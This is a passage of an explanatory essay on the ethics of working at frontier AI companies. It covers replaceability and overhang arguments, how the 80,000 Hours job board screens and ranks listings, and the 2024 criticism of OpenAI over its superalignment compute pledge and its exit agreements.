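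Some safety problems may also need many years of work, however good the models are. One respondent imagined a problem that would take 20 years to solve without artificial general intelligence and 10 years with it, in a world that survives only five years after building it. Those five years would be enough for half the work. The other half would take ten years without it, so people would have to start at least ten years before it arrived. Accelerating AI development would leave less time for this early work, and they couldn't make up the lost time later.

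The AI company Conjecture also rejects the overhang argument in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. It thinks people underestimate the harm of advancing capabilities and shouldn't advance them just because they have a plausible argument for it. That seems right for an individual applicant. An overhang is a good reason to doubt that every delay helps, but nobody knows how much of the time gained by a delay would be lost later. One engineer also can't tell whether their own work will shrink the overhang or add to it.

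### Could a careful company keep careless ones out?

80,000 Hours suggests that an unusually responsible company might reduce risk by moving faster, if its lead kept less cautious developers from entering the field. In that case, helping the company would be good even though it would leave less time for safety work. One survey respondent similarly expected that fewer organisations would be building the most dangerous systems if those systems arrived sooner.

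A company's success can also attract competitors. Besides the lost time, Habryka's main worry about ChatGPT was that it brought more companies into the race, including large ones he considered less careful than the existing leaders. A survey respondent called it extremely irresponsible to speed up supposedly friendly companies so that they reach artificial general intelligence first.

*Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, which a researcher wrote before joining the safety team at a frontier AI company, adds that the argument can't be true of every company at once. Each company's staff can still believe it about their own employer. Applicants who rely on it need to explain why their prospective employer is more careful than its rivals and why its success would discourage those rivals. The second claim is harder to defend, and ChatGPT's success is evidence against it.

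### Would someone else do the work anyway?

The effect of refusing one of these jobs depends on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would otherwise do the same work. Many people apply, so an applicant might think that refusing would change nothing.

In an invented example, a company's first choice for a job would produce 1.0 unit of work and the runner-up would produce 0.9. If the first choice declines, there is a 30% chance that the job stays unfilled and the company loses the whole unit, and a 70% chance that the runner-up takes it and the company loses only 0.1. By accepting, she therefore adds 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37 units on average, a little over a third of what she appears to contribute.

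Now suppose each unit of work does 4 points of good and 10 points of harm. If nobody could replace her, she would do a net harm of 6 points. Allowing for replaceability, she adds 1.48 points of good and 3.7 points of harm, a net harm of 2.22 points. Because replaceability reduces the good and the harm by the same proportion, it makes a harmful job less harmful but can't make it a good one.

The same discount applies to safety work. The researcher who was about to join a safety team thought far more people wanted such jobs than the companies could hire, and it was unclear how much worse the next candidate would be. 80,000 Hours says safety roles can be very hard to fill. Both could be true if most of the applicants aren't good enough. Suppose a security post would have a 60% chance of staying empty if the first-choice candidate turned it down, and the runner-up would produce only 0.5 units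 to the first choice's 1. By taking the job, the first choice would add 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 units, more than twice as much as in the first example.

The answer can change if the new employee does some good that the runner-up wouldn't have, such as giving away half her salary. Her replaceability reduces the harm she adds by taking the job, but not the value of her donation. The Oxford Uehiro Centre, a philosophy institute, published a post criticizing this reasoning as it appears in William MacAskill's paper *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*. The critic suspected that MacAskill gave too little weight to the harm done by lucrative jobs because he assumed someone else would take them. The post quotes a Wall Street veteran who believed that people in the mortgage securities business could never have given away enough to undo the damage they did.

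80,000 Hours, which MacAskill co-founded, now says the replaceability argument "isn't that strong" as an excuse for harmful work. A job offer suggests that the company expects the applicant to do the work better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and rapid hiring also suggest that AI companies are short of talented people. 80,000 Hours also thinks there is a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work yourself, even if someone else would do it.

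A related argument is that one person is too small a part of the field to matter. A survey respondent noted that around 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2021. One more person would increase that number by about 0.017%. The respondent thought the benefits of another safety-minded expert were likely to be much larger, but didn't extend the argument to large companies or funders.

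The calculation assumes that 6,000 people contribute equally, so one more person's work would bring AI forward by about an hour and a half per year, or six hours over four years. Christiano guessed that his own four years brought it forward by a few days, more than ten times as much. Many conference authors do nothing that brings transformative AI closer, while frontier AI companies try to hire people who will. Even a small share of the responsibility for a catastrophe would also be terrible.

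### Is it ever right to take a harmful job?

*Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* sets out 80,000 Hours' general position. In the vast majority of cases, it advises people not to take a job whose direct effects are seriously harmful, even if they expect to do more good overall. It accepts that every job does some harm, since doctors, for example, make mistakes, and some of their patients die.

Part of its reasoning is practical. A harmful job can damage a person's character and reputation, as well as the reputation of any movement they belong to. It can also make similar jobs more acceptable to people who won't use them to do any good. People often overestimate the benefits of such a job, especially when they stand to gain money or status. There is also usually a harmless job that is almost as useful.

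The other reasons are moral. Some harmful work violates people's rights. Someone who believes only consequences matter should still allow for being wrong, since fewer than a quarter of the 931 philosophers in a survey cited by 80,000 Hours accepted or leaned towards that view. People are also less likely to cooperate with someone who ignores what everyone else considers wrong. A post from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2013) describes a related belief, that causing harm matters more morally than providing an equal benefit. For example, it seems wrong to bomb a target if the raid would save 101 civilians but kill 100 others as a side effect. By the same reasoning, it would be wrong to take a job that does only slightly more good than harm.

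80,000 Hours allows exceptions. Its impression is that many philosophers would accept a serious harm if the benefits were about 100 times larger, though some would settle for 10 times and others would want over 1,000. 80,000 Hours suggests that two to five times might be enough if the harm is only a side effect. When the benefits are less than 100 times larger than the harms, it says readers should probably refuse the job if they would be harming people as a means to an end, if those people haven't consented, or if the arrangement is exploitative or unjust.

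If an engineer scales up models at a frontier AI company, any harm he does is a side effect, which counts in his favour. But he would be putting everyone alive at risk, and most of them haven't agreed to it, so under this test he should probably refuse the job unless the benefits are enormous. A security engineer has much less to justify, because protecting a model from thieves doesn't obviously make it more powerful.

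The ratio of benefit to harm is also much harder to estimate for AI than for other work. In finance, 80,000 Hours calculated that giving $50,000 a year to a very effective malaria charity does as much good as giving $4 million to randomly chosen Americans. It estimated that a typical finance job does roughly $70,000 of damage to the economy each year, and concluded that the benefits were over 50 times larger. No comparable figures exist for AI. Christiano and Habryka couldn't agree on how many weeks were lost because of ChatGPT. Even if they had agreed, they would still have had to estimate how much harm a lost week does.

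The researcher who was about to join a safety team felt some of the same unease, and thought it reasonable to feel bad about working for an organisation that is building such a risky technology, even in a job that makes it safer.

### The case for never joining

Joe Rogero, a former reliability engineer, thinks people who want AI to go well shouldn't work at these companies at all. He works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns advanced AI could cause human extinction. In *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab* (2025), he writes that software engineers often ask him whether they should take such a job, and he always says no.

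Rogero argues that these companies' work brings extinction closer, because they mainly produce research that makes AI more powerful and none of them is on track to control AI that is smarter than people. He includes most of their safety research in this criticism, because he thinks it makes continued scaling possible or provides an excuse for it without solving the hardest problems. For instance, RLHF made chatbots easier to sell, and developers can use tests for dangerous abilities as targets for improving a model. In February 2024, critics of the job board raised a similar objection to its safety listings.

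He also doubts that employees can do much good in other ways. A new recruit who hopes to warn the public about a disaster may not be senior enough to see the evidence. Whistleblowers usually get only one chance, and they may wait too long for proof that would convince outsiders. Employees who try to change a company's direction have to work against its financial interests, and he notes that many safety-focused staff have already left OpenAI. He thinks people can learn without these jobs, because anyone good enough to get one can probably do high-quality research elsewhere. He would rather they worked on policy and technical governance, or at independent research groups such as METR and Redwood Research.

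Rogero supports many kinds of alignment research, although he expects most to fail, and he thinks many would advance capabilities very little. But he objects to doing this research for companies that will apply anything useful to their next model.

Rogero's case is strongest against people who take capabilities jobs and hope to do good on the side, and 80,000 Hours mostly agrees with him there. It is weaker against safety research, because it depends on his near-certainty that the companies will fail to make powerful AI safe. If they have even a modest chance of succeeding, a researcher who raises that chance slightly might do good that far outweighs the harm of speeding up AI by a few days. Someone inside the companies also has to put outside research into practice. His arguments hardly apply to information security, which is useful even at a reckless company.

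## How does the job board choose which company jobs to list?

80,000 Hours' advice depends on distinguishing safety roles from capabilities roles. For the job board, its staff have to make this distinction for each advert, which the companies write.

### From vacancy page to listing

On the job board's front page, 80,000 Hours describes the jobs as "handpicked". The board's FAQ shows that the picking is usually quick. Staff regularly check the vacancy pages of a list of organisations and also hear about jobs from experts, colleagues and people who send in links. They review these jobs and publish the ones that pass.

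If staff know the organisation and the type of job, they normally spend less than a minute on the details. They take longer over an unfamiliar organisation or a job they are unsure about, and sometimes consult an outside expert or a colleague who knows the field. 80,000 Hours says that evaluating jobs is difficult and that its time and expertise are limited.

A one-minute review is enough to reject a sales job, and probably enough for most jobs at a small safety nonprofit, where nearly everyone works towards the same goal. It is much less adequate for a research job at OpenAI or Anthropic, because similarly worded adverts can lead to very different work. The job board's staff know these companies well, so such a job is likely to get the short review unless something looks odd. Knowing which teams do what would help them, but that knowledge goes out of date whenever a company reorganises.

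80,000 Hours also uses large language models to help condense job descriptions into bullet points for the board, so both the reviewer and the reader start from the company's own account of the job. Critics objected to this in 2024.

### Two reasons to list a job

A job can qualify because it helps solve one of the problems 80,000 Hours considers most pressing, or because it builds career capital for solving them later. Many jobs do both, and 80,000 Hours expects career capital to be a main benefit of junior ones. Some listings have a "Career development" tag, which means the job is mainly a way to learn. Conor Barnes, who manages the board, gives the examples of learning about policy at a think tank and getting AI security experience at a cybersecurity organisation.

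80,000 Hours thinks frontier AI companies offer some of the best career capital in the field, so almost any technical job at one would pass the career capital test. It excludes most of these jobs under a separate rule against capabilities roles at these companies, described below.

As in its career review, 80,000 Hours judges individual jobs rather than whole organisations. It may list a job at an organisation it considers harmful if the job does good in itself, gives someone a chance to improve the organisation, or teaches valuable skills. But it advises people to take even a harmless job at a harmful organisation only if it is significantly better than their other options.

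Staff can't apply that last test because they don't know each applicant's alternatives, so they leave it to the applicant. 80,000 Hours' *Anthropic* page tells readers to take a safety role at a frontier company only if they have a confident case for its impact compared with their alternatives and have discussed that case with other people. A job can therefore pass the review and still be wrong for most people who see it.

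### What a missing job means

80,000 Hours asks readers to treat a listing as a positive signal and a missing job as a neutral one. It thinks there is a good chance that a reader's best option isn't on the board. Staff may not have heard of a new organisation or may know little about its field, and they find it harder to assess vacancies that aren't in English. Some large organisations advertise too many jobs for staff to pick out the best.

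This advice is sensible for a small charity but not for frontier AI companies, because 80,000 Hours staff deliberately leave most of those companies' jobs off the board. If a reader finds a marketing job at Anthropic that isn't listed, the most likely reason is that 80,000 Hours wouldn't recommend it.

In a 2024 reply on the EA Forum, collected in *All of Conor Barnes's Comments + Replies*, Barnes wrote that staff had left out some "safety-ish" jobs at OpenAI because they weren't confident that the work was focused on safety. When a safety job is missing from the board, readers can't tell whether staff doubted its focus on safety or overlooked it.

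### Which jobs appear first

The order of the listings matters because few people will read them all. The board had 909 jobs on 31 August 2026, according to data from 80,000 Hours. Readers can sort them by publication date, closing date, or either of two scores that combine a job's age with a rating from staff. 80,000 Hours based both scores on an old formula from Hacker News, a website for sharing and discussing technology news.

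The score for the order called "Recent Ranked" is:

(rating + 1) ÷ (working days since publication)^1.8 × 1000

The "Ranked" order uses the same formula with an exponent of 1.1. In both orders, a better rating raises the score and age lowers it, but age counts for much less in "Ranked". Adding 1 ensures that a job rated zero still gets a score, and multiplying by 1000 only makes the numbers easier to read.

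Here is how two jobs with invented ratings would compare:

| | Rating | Working days since publication | "Recent Ranked" score | "Ranked" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 9 | 5 | 552 | 1703 |
| Job B | 2 | 2 | 862 | 1400 |

Job A is two and a half times as old as job B, so job B comes first in "Recent Ranked" and job A comes first in "Ranked". With these ratings, job A stays ahead until it is about twice as old as job B in "Recent Ranked", and about three times as old in "Ranked".

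Every job eventually moves down the list as it ages. After 20 working days, a job has less than 0.5% of its first-day score in "Recent Ranked" and less than 4% in "Ranked". This probably helps large, fast-growing companies, because an employer that advertises new jobs every week can keep some of them near the top even if staff rate them as middling.

80,000 Hours publishes the formulas in its FAQ but doesn't explain there how staff decide on a rating. In 2025, Barnes said that some jobs on the board could do much more good than others. He planned to feature the best ones slightly more prominently, and was relying on conversations with experts to guess which they were.

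### The rules for frontier AI companies

In 2025 Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, criticised the job board in a comment on 80,000 Hours' announcement of its new video channel. He said the board listed dozens of jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and similar companies, including jobs in capabilities development, lobbying and propaganda. He thought even the safety jobs existed for public relations and did nothing to slow AI down.

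Barnes replied that the board's policy was not to post capabilities roles at frontier companies, and asked Miller which jobs he had in mind. Barnes said staff aimed to list jobs that could meaningfully contribute to safety and to avoid safety-washing, which means presenting work as safety work when it does little to reduce risk. He accepted that they could get this wrong and asked people to report any job that was about safety in name only.

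Another commenter suggested that 80,000 Hours might be advertising harmful jobs so that better people would fill them. Barnes said it wouldn't list a job it thought was net harmful in the hope that a reader would do less harm than someone else, because that was "too morally fraught to propose to a stranger". It also wouldn't list a job that someone would have to do badly in order to do good. For example, it couldn't list a job promoting a reckless company, expecting a worried reader to do it half-heartedly.

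Barnes said staff might make an exception for a job in which the average recruit would make the world worse but a user of the board would make it better, because applicants from the board typically know about effective altruism. He couldn't immediately think of an example. The exception would be hard to apply safely, since anyone can use a public website. 80,000 Hours was also announcing a video channel meant to reach people who had never heard of the organisation, so the board's typical user might soon be different.

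Miller didn't name any jobs in his next reply. He argued that Barnes was assuming people could control superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than humans), and that no serious thinker had made a principled case that this was possible over the long term. If it isn't possible, he wrote, all safety research at companies trying to build such AI is safety-washing. More careful screening wouldn't answer this objection, because Barnes' rules assume the research has some chance of working, and Miller would reject even the research jobs that pass.

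Barnes answered the complaint about capabilities jobs more fully than the one about lobbying. None of the rules he gave excludes policy jobs, which the board still lists.

### What the board lists now

In November 2026, 80,000 Hours showed these numbers of open roles at some of the organisations it profiles:

| Employer | Type | Open roles |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier AI company | 39 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier AI company | 28 |
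| OpenAI | Frontier AI company | 28 |
| FAR AI | Safety research organisation | 17 |
| US government | Government | 15 |
| UK government | Government | 14 |
| Apollo Research | Research and auditing organisation | 11 |
| RAND | Think tank | 7 |
| Redwood Research | Safety research nonprofit | 5 |

The three frontier AI companies had 95 roles in total, about a tenth of the board if it was still roughly the same size as in August. All three entries had the label "AI safety, policy & security roles only". Neither xAI nor Meta had a profile, although staff could still list jobs at companies without one. These listings are consistent with Barnes' rules, but they date from more than a year after Miller's complaint, so they can't show what he saw in 2025.

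The word "policy" in the label could include the lobbying Miller objected to. Policy employees might help lawmakers design safety tests or try to persuade them not to regulate the company, and some jobs involve both. On 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* page, staff say they are confident recommending only roles that work on safety and security issues, and they say the same about Anthropic. They presumably count some policy work as safety work, but readers have to study each job to find out what it involves.

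Research jobs, such as Anthropic's job studying recursive self-improvement, can be just as hard to classify. *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board*, which includes most of 80,000 Hours' full-time listings, labelled that job both as having a direct high impact on an important cause and as a way to build career capital. 80,000 Hours' reviewers have to judge adverts of this kind, though the job's appearance on the other board doesn't prove that 80,000 Hours had listed it.

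Staff sometimes change their minds about a listing. In 2024, 80,000 Hours removed a job for a "prompt engineer / librarian", someone who writes and organises instructions for AI models. Barnes said staff had concluded that the job was below their current bar, and that he didn't expect everyone to agree with their judgement calls.

Most vacancies at these companies are much easier to reject. In March 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), an analysis of the companies' hiring pages. Research made up only 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related work was the largest category at both, having grown within a year from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Much of the growth was in technical jobs helping customers to use AI.

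Those percentages don't show how many of the vacancies are safety roles, because much research makes models more powerful and most security and policy jobs aren't research jobs. But we can use the figures to estimate roughly how selective 80,000 Hours is. Denain and Hutcheson counted 21 jobs at OpenAI connected with designing its own chips, or 3% of its vacancies, which implies a total of about 700. 80,000 Hours listed 30 roles on its OpenAI page, roughly 4% of that total. This share is approximate because the 3% is rounded and the two counts may come from different months.

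Staff appear to have left out around 95% of OpenAI's vacancies, which fits their statement that they "do not recommend almost any roles" there. But vacancies are an imperfect guide to hiring, since a company may hire ten people through one advert and nobody through another.

### The July 2026 change

In July 2026 Barnes decided to stop listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. He explained in 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* that AI models released since late 2025, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos, had improved faster than he expected. He now thought it quite plausible that transformative AI would arrive within five years, very unlikely that progress would level off, and relatively unlikely that things would go well by default. He concluded that experienced people could do much more good by working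 on AI, even if they cared most about human health or animal welfare.

Barnes kept entry-level and junior jobs in the three fields, and slightly widened the criteria for them, because they build career capital. Many global health and animal charities linked to effective altruism expect staff to think carefully about probabilities and expected benefits, which is also useful in work on AI. Barnes acknowledged that he values these jobs differently from the charities that advertise them, because he hopes the people who train in them will later move to AI. He thought the charities were still better off than if he didn't list their jobs.

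Nothing changed for biosecurity, nuclear security, building effective altruism or macrostrategy (research into the largest questions about humanity's future). Barnes thinks all of these matter more as AI becomes powerful. For example, AI could help someone make a biological weapon, or it could upset the balance between nuclear powers.

He accepted that it is easier to make progress on the other problems, but thought AI's urgency and importance outweighed this. He also addressed the objection that some people are better suited to other fields, answering that every field needs operations, strategy and communications staff. That answer works well for an accountant but poorly for a scientist who has spent 15 years on the welfare of farmed chickens, and the change mainly affects people with that much experience.

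Barnes didn't expect to lose many users. Since the organisation first shifted its focus to AI in 2025, roughly 88% of the board's users had clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to transformative AI, 8% only or mostly on other jobs, and 4% on a balance of the two. But these figures partly reflect earlier choices by staff, since users can only click on jobs that are listed. In 2025 Barnes had already raised the bar for jobs unrelated to AI and moved much of the time spent finding them to AI safety. The figures are therefore better evidence that few of the remaining users would miss those jobs than that few people ever wanted them. Barnes didn't rely on the figures heavily, and said that even a significant fall in engagement wouldn't justify continuing to list jobs he thought less promising.

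He accepted that he might be wrong, and 80,000 Hours now links more prominently to three other boards for people who want jobs in the fields it has cut back. One of them, *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board*, also brings jobs selected by 80,000 Hours to a wider audience. It began adding full-time jobs in April 2026, as Hasselblad (2026) explains in *The EA Opportunities Board now has full-time roles*, and by July it had about 7,900 visitors a month. Around 48% of its visitors didn't use other popular boards, such as 80,000 Hours', to find such jobs. Some of them may find an Anthropic job that 80,000 Hours selected without seeing the warning on 80,000 Hours' Anthropic page.

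## What did critics say in 2024 about trusting the companies' own claims?

In 2024 several people who worried about AI risk accused 80,000 Hours of taking the companies at their word. They posted their criticisms on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, in February and again in July, by which time news from OpenAI had given them much better evidence.

### The February complaint

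In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt Ellen (2024) argued that safety researchers do harm by working at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. He thought engineers were making models more complex faster than anyone could learn to contain them. He also thought managers under competitive pressure could move safety staff onto other work, and that having a safety team helped a company win over lawmakers and idealistic recruits.

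In a comment under the post, he discussed the job board. He had first complained to 80,000 Hours by email in May 2023, after finding jobs in its AI safety category that seemed to have little to do with safety. One was for an IT engineer to support OpenAI's office computers and network, and another was for a product manager at Anthropic who would build prototypes to learn how AI could solve users' problems.

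Ellen also objected to how the board described the companies. It called Anthropic a safety and research company working to build "reliable, interpretable, and steerable" AI systems, which is very close to how Anthropic describes itself. He thought this made the company look more careful than it had been. He guessed that more than half of the board's users knew little about the companies' past behaviour, and he wanted the listings to warn them.

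After the email, 80,000 Hours removed one job, for a software engineer on OpenAI's human data team. According to Ellen, staff said the job now looked more focused on capabilities than it had in the advert they originally received. If so, a company can change an advert after it passes review, and a single check before publication won't catch the change.

Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the career review, answered the forum post on the day it appeared. He disagreed that safety research at these companies was harmful. He also said that working at one could be the best career step for some readers, "even in non-safety roles", and gave this as the core reason for listing such jobs. So staff had deliberately listed some product jobs as good career steps, and hadn't necessarily mistaken them for safety jobs. That was a fair reply to the charge that the companies had fooled staff, but it made it harder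 to defend listing the jobs under AI safety.

Barnes followed up five days later to say that the board's descriptions of the companies had linked to the career review since June 2023, but staff had accidentally deleted the links a few weeks earlier while changing a database. He restored them and took down the listing for a prompt engineer job at Anthropic, which Ellen had also complained about. Ellen asked how many applicants read the review before applying. In July, Ellen wrote that staff had never responded to his criticisms of the review.

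Another commenter, Derek Shiller, thought safety staff could be useful even with little power, because they could watch what the company was doing, keep their colleagues thinking about the risks and expose reckless behaviour. Ellen replied that this last point was the crux for him. If employees blew the whistle on bad engineering practices, he would have some hope that safety researchers at these companies did more good than harm. Within a few months former OpenAI staff were publicly criticising the company, but mostly over its priorities and leadership. Ellen had been thinking of things like untested products and the misuse of personal data.

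### What happened at OpenAI

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team that would look for ways to control AI much smarter than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. They planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research roughly as well as a person, and run it with vast amounts of computing power. They hoped to solve the core technical problems within four years. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

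On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, explaining that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (Fortune, 2023). The staff rebelled, and the company rehired him. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, said he deeply regretted his part in it. He and several other directors involved stepped down from the board, and he never went back to work at OpenAI.

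Sutskever formally left in May 2024, and Leike resigned days later. OpenAI then told the rest of the superalignment team, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team had never received anything close to that share, according to about six people familiar with its work. They said it got far less through the normal quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for more. Most of them said the problem got worse after Altman returned, because Sutskever had been the only member of the team with enough influence to win these arguments. One said the team had been short of computing power from the start.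 The team published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but it lacked the chips for its more ambitious ideas.

The wording of OpenAI's pledge was ambiguous, though critics of 80,000 Hours often described it as a simple broken promise, and some called it a lie. OpenAI had promised the computing power to the problem of superintelligence alignment and expected many teams to contribute, although it called the new team its "chief basic research bet". It also hadn't set a schedule for providing the computing power. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023, then on the narrowest reading it owed 20 units by July 2027. It could have supplied 5 units a year, or 1 unit a year for three years and 17 in the fourth. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned which of these OpenAI meant, or whether it meant 20% every year.

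So OpenAI hadn't missed a deadline when it disbanded the team after ten months. But it had refused the team's requests and given it far less than the announcement implied, and it didn't respond when Kahn asked for comment. I think OpenAI broke its promise in substance. No outsider could have checked that promise, even though it contained a precise number, and anyone relying on a company's description of a safety team has the same difficulty.

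Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and said the company needed to raise its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. According to Kahn, they planned to put much more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was developing than on theoretical work about controlling future ones. Testing can also reduce risk, but it is closer to what a company has to do anyway before it releases a product.

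Also in May, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported seeing an OpenAI exit agreement that banned former staff from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, or even admitting that the agreement existed (*OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). Staff who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the share of the company they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars.

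Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. He promised to fix the paperwork. Business Insider then reported that Vox had published an April 2023 document that cast doubt on his claim not to have known. The papers setting up the company that handles OpenAI's equity gave it sweeping powers, and Altman had signed them. He may not have read them closely, but they were important enough that a chief executive should have.

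Once news of the agreements broke in May 2024, outsiders could no longer take much comfort from how few former safety staff had complained about other things at OpenAI. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their equity or both.

### The call to delist OpenAI

In July 2024 Raymond Arnold, who posts as Raemon, published *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*. He cited the pledge, the exit agreements and warnings from former staff, some made to him privately, that OpenAI wasn't on track to handle artificial general intelligence safely. He also cited Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, who had said that Altman repeatedly gave the board false information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, OpenAI's directors couldn't rely on what its chief executive told them about safety, and a job board manager relying on an advert was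 in a much worse position to judge.

Arnold's request was narrower than Ellen's view that nobody should do safety research at these companies. He thought some people might be right to work at OpenAI, and he did not object to 80,000 Hours publishing articles on how to decide. But he thought doing good there took unusual skill, because a researcher would have to get on with OpenAI's leaders without adopting their views, and keep choosing projects that reduced catastrophic risk over projects that improved the next product. He thought people who could do that would probably already know former OpenAI staff and not need a job board. He also leaned towards removing Anthropic's jobs, but thought the case was less clear.

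He was least sure about information security jobs. He accepted it was reasonable to think a security engineer could do good even at a company with a poor safety culture. He still wanted those jobs removed because he thought OpenAI had exploited effective altruists and should find its own security staff, but he admitted he had no decisive argument for this.

One commenter, JackM, objected that OpenAI would fill the jobs anyway, probably with people who cared less about safety. Arnold replied that replaceability made the effect of one more recruit close to zero, but still slightly harmful, because OpenAI was good at drawing competent people into capabilities work. He guessed, very pessimistically, that joining became worth discussing at around the 99.5th percentile of effective altruists.

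A commenter called Elizabeth asked who would both do good in one of these jobs and need 80,000 Hours to tell them about it. She argued that OpenAI was the most publicised AI company in the world, so anyone who hadn't thought of applying was unlikely to be a strong safety researcher. She made an exception for security specialists, who might not have considered it. Jeff Kaufman, who defended listing useful jobs at bad employers, accepted her point about OpenAI's safety research jobs and said he wouldn't object if the board dropped them. He rejected her other argument, that a job board should exclude any company that had threatened to take back pay its staff had already earned. He thought such threats were terrible behaviour, but that a job at the company might still be important enough to list.

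Elizabeth's question weakens the case for the listings more than the case for the jobs, but it leaves out people who know about OpenAI and are undecided. A listing might persuade some of them to apply, and she thought it would do so mainly through a halo effect, by making the job seem approved by 80,000 Hours.

Others wanted to go further. Geoffrey Miller argued that a decade of trying to influence AI companies from the inside had failed, and that effective altruists should treat work in the industry as shameful. He said they couldn't do that while advertising its jobs. Linda Linsefors, who organises AI safety communities, said she was considering boycotting 80,000 Hours until it put warning labels on the listings.

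### How Barnes defended the listings

Barnes replied on 3 July. He agreed that OpenAI had been seriously manipulative, and said he had lost confidence that it would prioritise work on existential safety (preventing human extinction and similar disasters). After the news of the previous weeks, he had already limited the job board's OpenAI listings to security and direct safety work, a small percentage of the jobs the company advertised. The board had previously also listed OpenAI jobs with a looser connection to safety.

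Ellen pointed out that this understated the change, because only five months earlier Hilton had defended listing jobs that weren't about safety. Ellen was right about the earlier policy. He also complained that staff had tightened the listings only after the superalignment team collapsed, three years after the first group of safety researchers left OpenAI, and that the board still listed 33 jobs at Anthropic. 80,000 Hours eventually moved a good part of the way towards its critics' position. By 2025, as Barnes told Miller, the board excluded capabilities roles at every frontier AI company.

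Barnes defended the remaining jobs but not OpenAI itself. On security, he made the career review's argument that protecting models does good even at a reckless company. He also thought talented people should do safety research at OpenAI even if they had little power and their work came second to capabilities. A commenter called Rebecca replied that the problem could be worse than a lack of power. The superalignment team hadn't received the computing power it needed for its research, she noted, and a new recruit in that position might not reduce risk or learn much except how to fight for resources.

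The argument then turned to one advert, for a researcher in OpenAI's Alignment Science group. The tasks included writing fast, clean code for training models, running experiments, building tools to manage human feedback and finding new ways to use language models in alignment research. OpenAI wanted people who were keen to "push the frontiers" of what language models could do and who hoped to keep powerful AI under human control. Arnold thought there was a 60% chance that this was really a capabilities job. He asked how high that chance would have to be before Barnes would remove a job.

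Barnes wouldn't give a probability. He pointed to the description of the team, which said it was working on ways to make AI follow human intent even when it became too capable for people to supervise directly. In that context he thought the tasks looked fine. He had come to judge OpenAI's jobs mainly by team:

- He was excited for people to join Alignment Science.
- He thought it was good for people to work on Preparedness, whose task was to identify, track and prepare for catastrophic risks from frontier models.
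- He was more cautious about Safety Systems, where safety work could blend into product work, and thought the board might need to list fewer of its jobs.

He said the disagreement came down to whether the descriptions were "straightforward lies", and he didn't expect them to be. He accepted that the teams might be short of resources.

Arnold thought lying was only one possibility. OpenAI might use "alignment" to mean something broader than its readers assumed. Its staff might sincerely but wrongly believe that making today's models behave well would teach them how to control much more powerful ones. Or they might be right about that but not do the work well enough to outweigh the harm of helping OpenAI. In each case, the description could be honest and the job still a bad one to recommend. I think Arnold was right, and Barnes's reply didn't address this.

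Arnold also overreached when he said OpenAI had dropped its restrictions on military use and treated this as further evidence that its promises meant little. Oliver Habryka, himself a critic of OpenAI, objected that the company had never promised to refuse military customers and had simply allowed more people to use its product. He said that treating this as a broken promise would make it harder to hold OpenAI to the promises it had made. Arnold said he would look into the history and edited his comment.

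### Telling a safety job from a relabelled one

A job advert is poor evidence for either side, because safety researchers and capabilities researchers do many of the same tasks, such as writing training code and running experiments on language models. Their work differs in the questions they are trying to answer and in what the company does with the results, and a list of tasks doesn't show either of these.

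On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, readers of *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* estimated how likely OpenAI's safety jobs were to be genuine. Elizabeth defined a genuine safety role as one in which any qualified person would improve safety faster than capabilities, and put the chance that OpenAI had such a job at about zero. Another commenter was about 55% confident that a job OpenAI called "safety" had much to do with existential safety, and 25% confident that it did existential safety more good than harm. They would have given a higher figure for a job that OpenAI explicitly described as superalignment work.

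A third commenter thought 55% was too low for jobs that appeared to focus on existential safety. OpenAI had recently published papers on interpretability and on supervising AI that is hard for people to check, which were plainly attempts at safety research. The commenter believed that people who joined to do such research had generally not ended up on capabilities or product teams against their will. Someone else had heard of OpenAI staff being heavily pressured to make their safety work useful for products. Neither commenter gave names or cases, so it is hard to know how common either experience was.

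The commenters were measuring different things, so their figures disagree less than they seem to. One commenter's definition of a safety job would include excellent, published research on controlling advanced AI even if OpenAI ignored it, since other companies could use the results. Elizabeth came to accept part of this. She said she had confused producing useful research with making OpenAI's own products safer, and that OpenAI might well fund research that helped others or was cheap to apply. She still gave less than a 5% chance that OpenAI would slow production by 20% or more to reduce existential risk.

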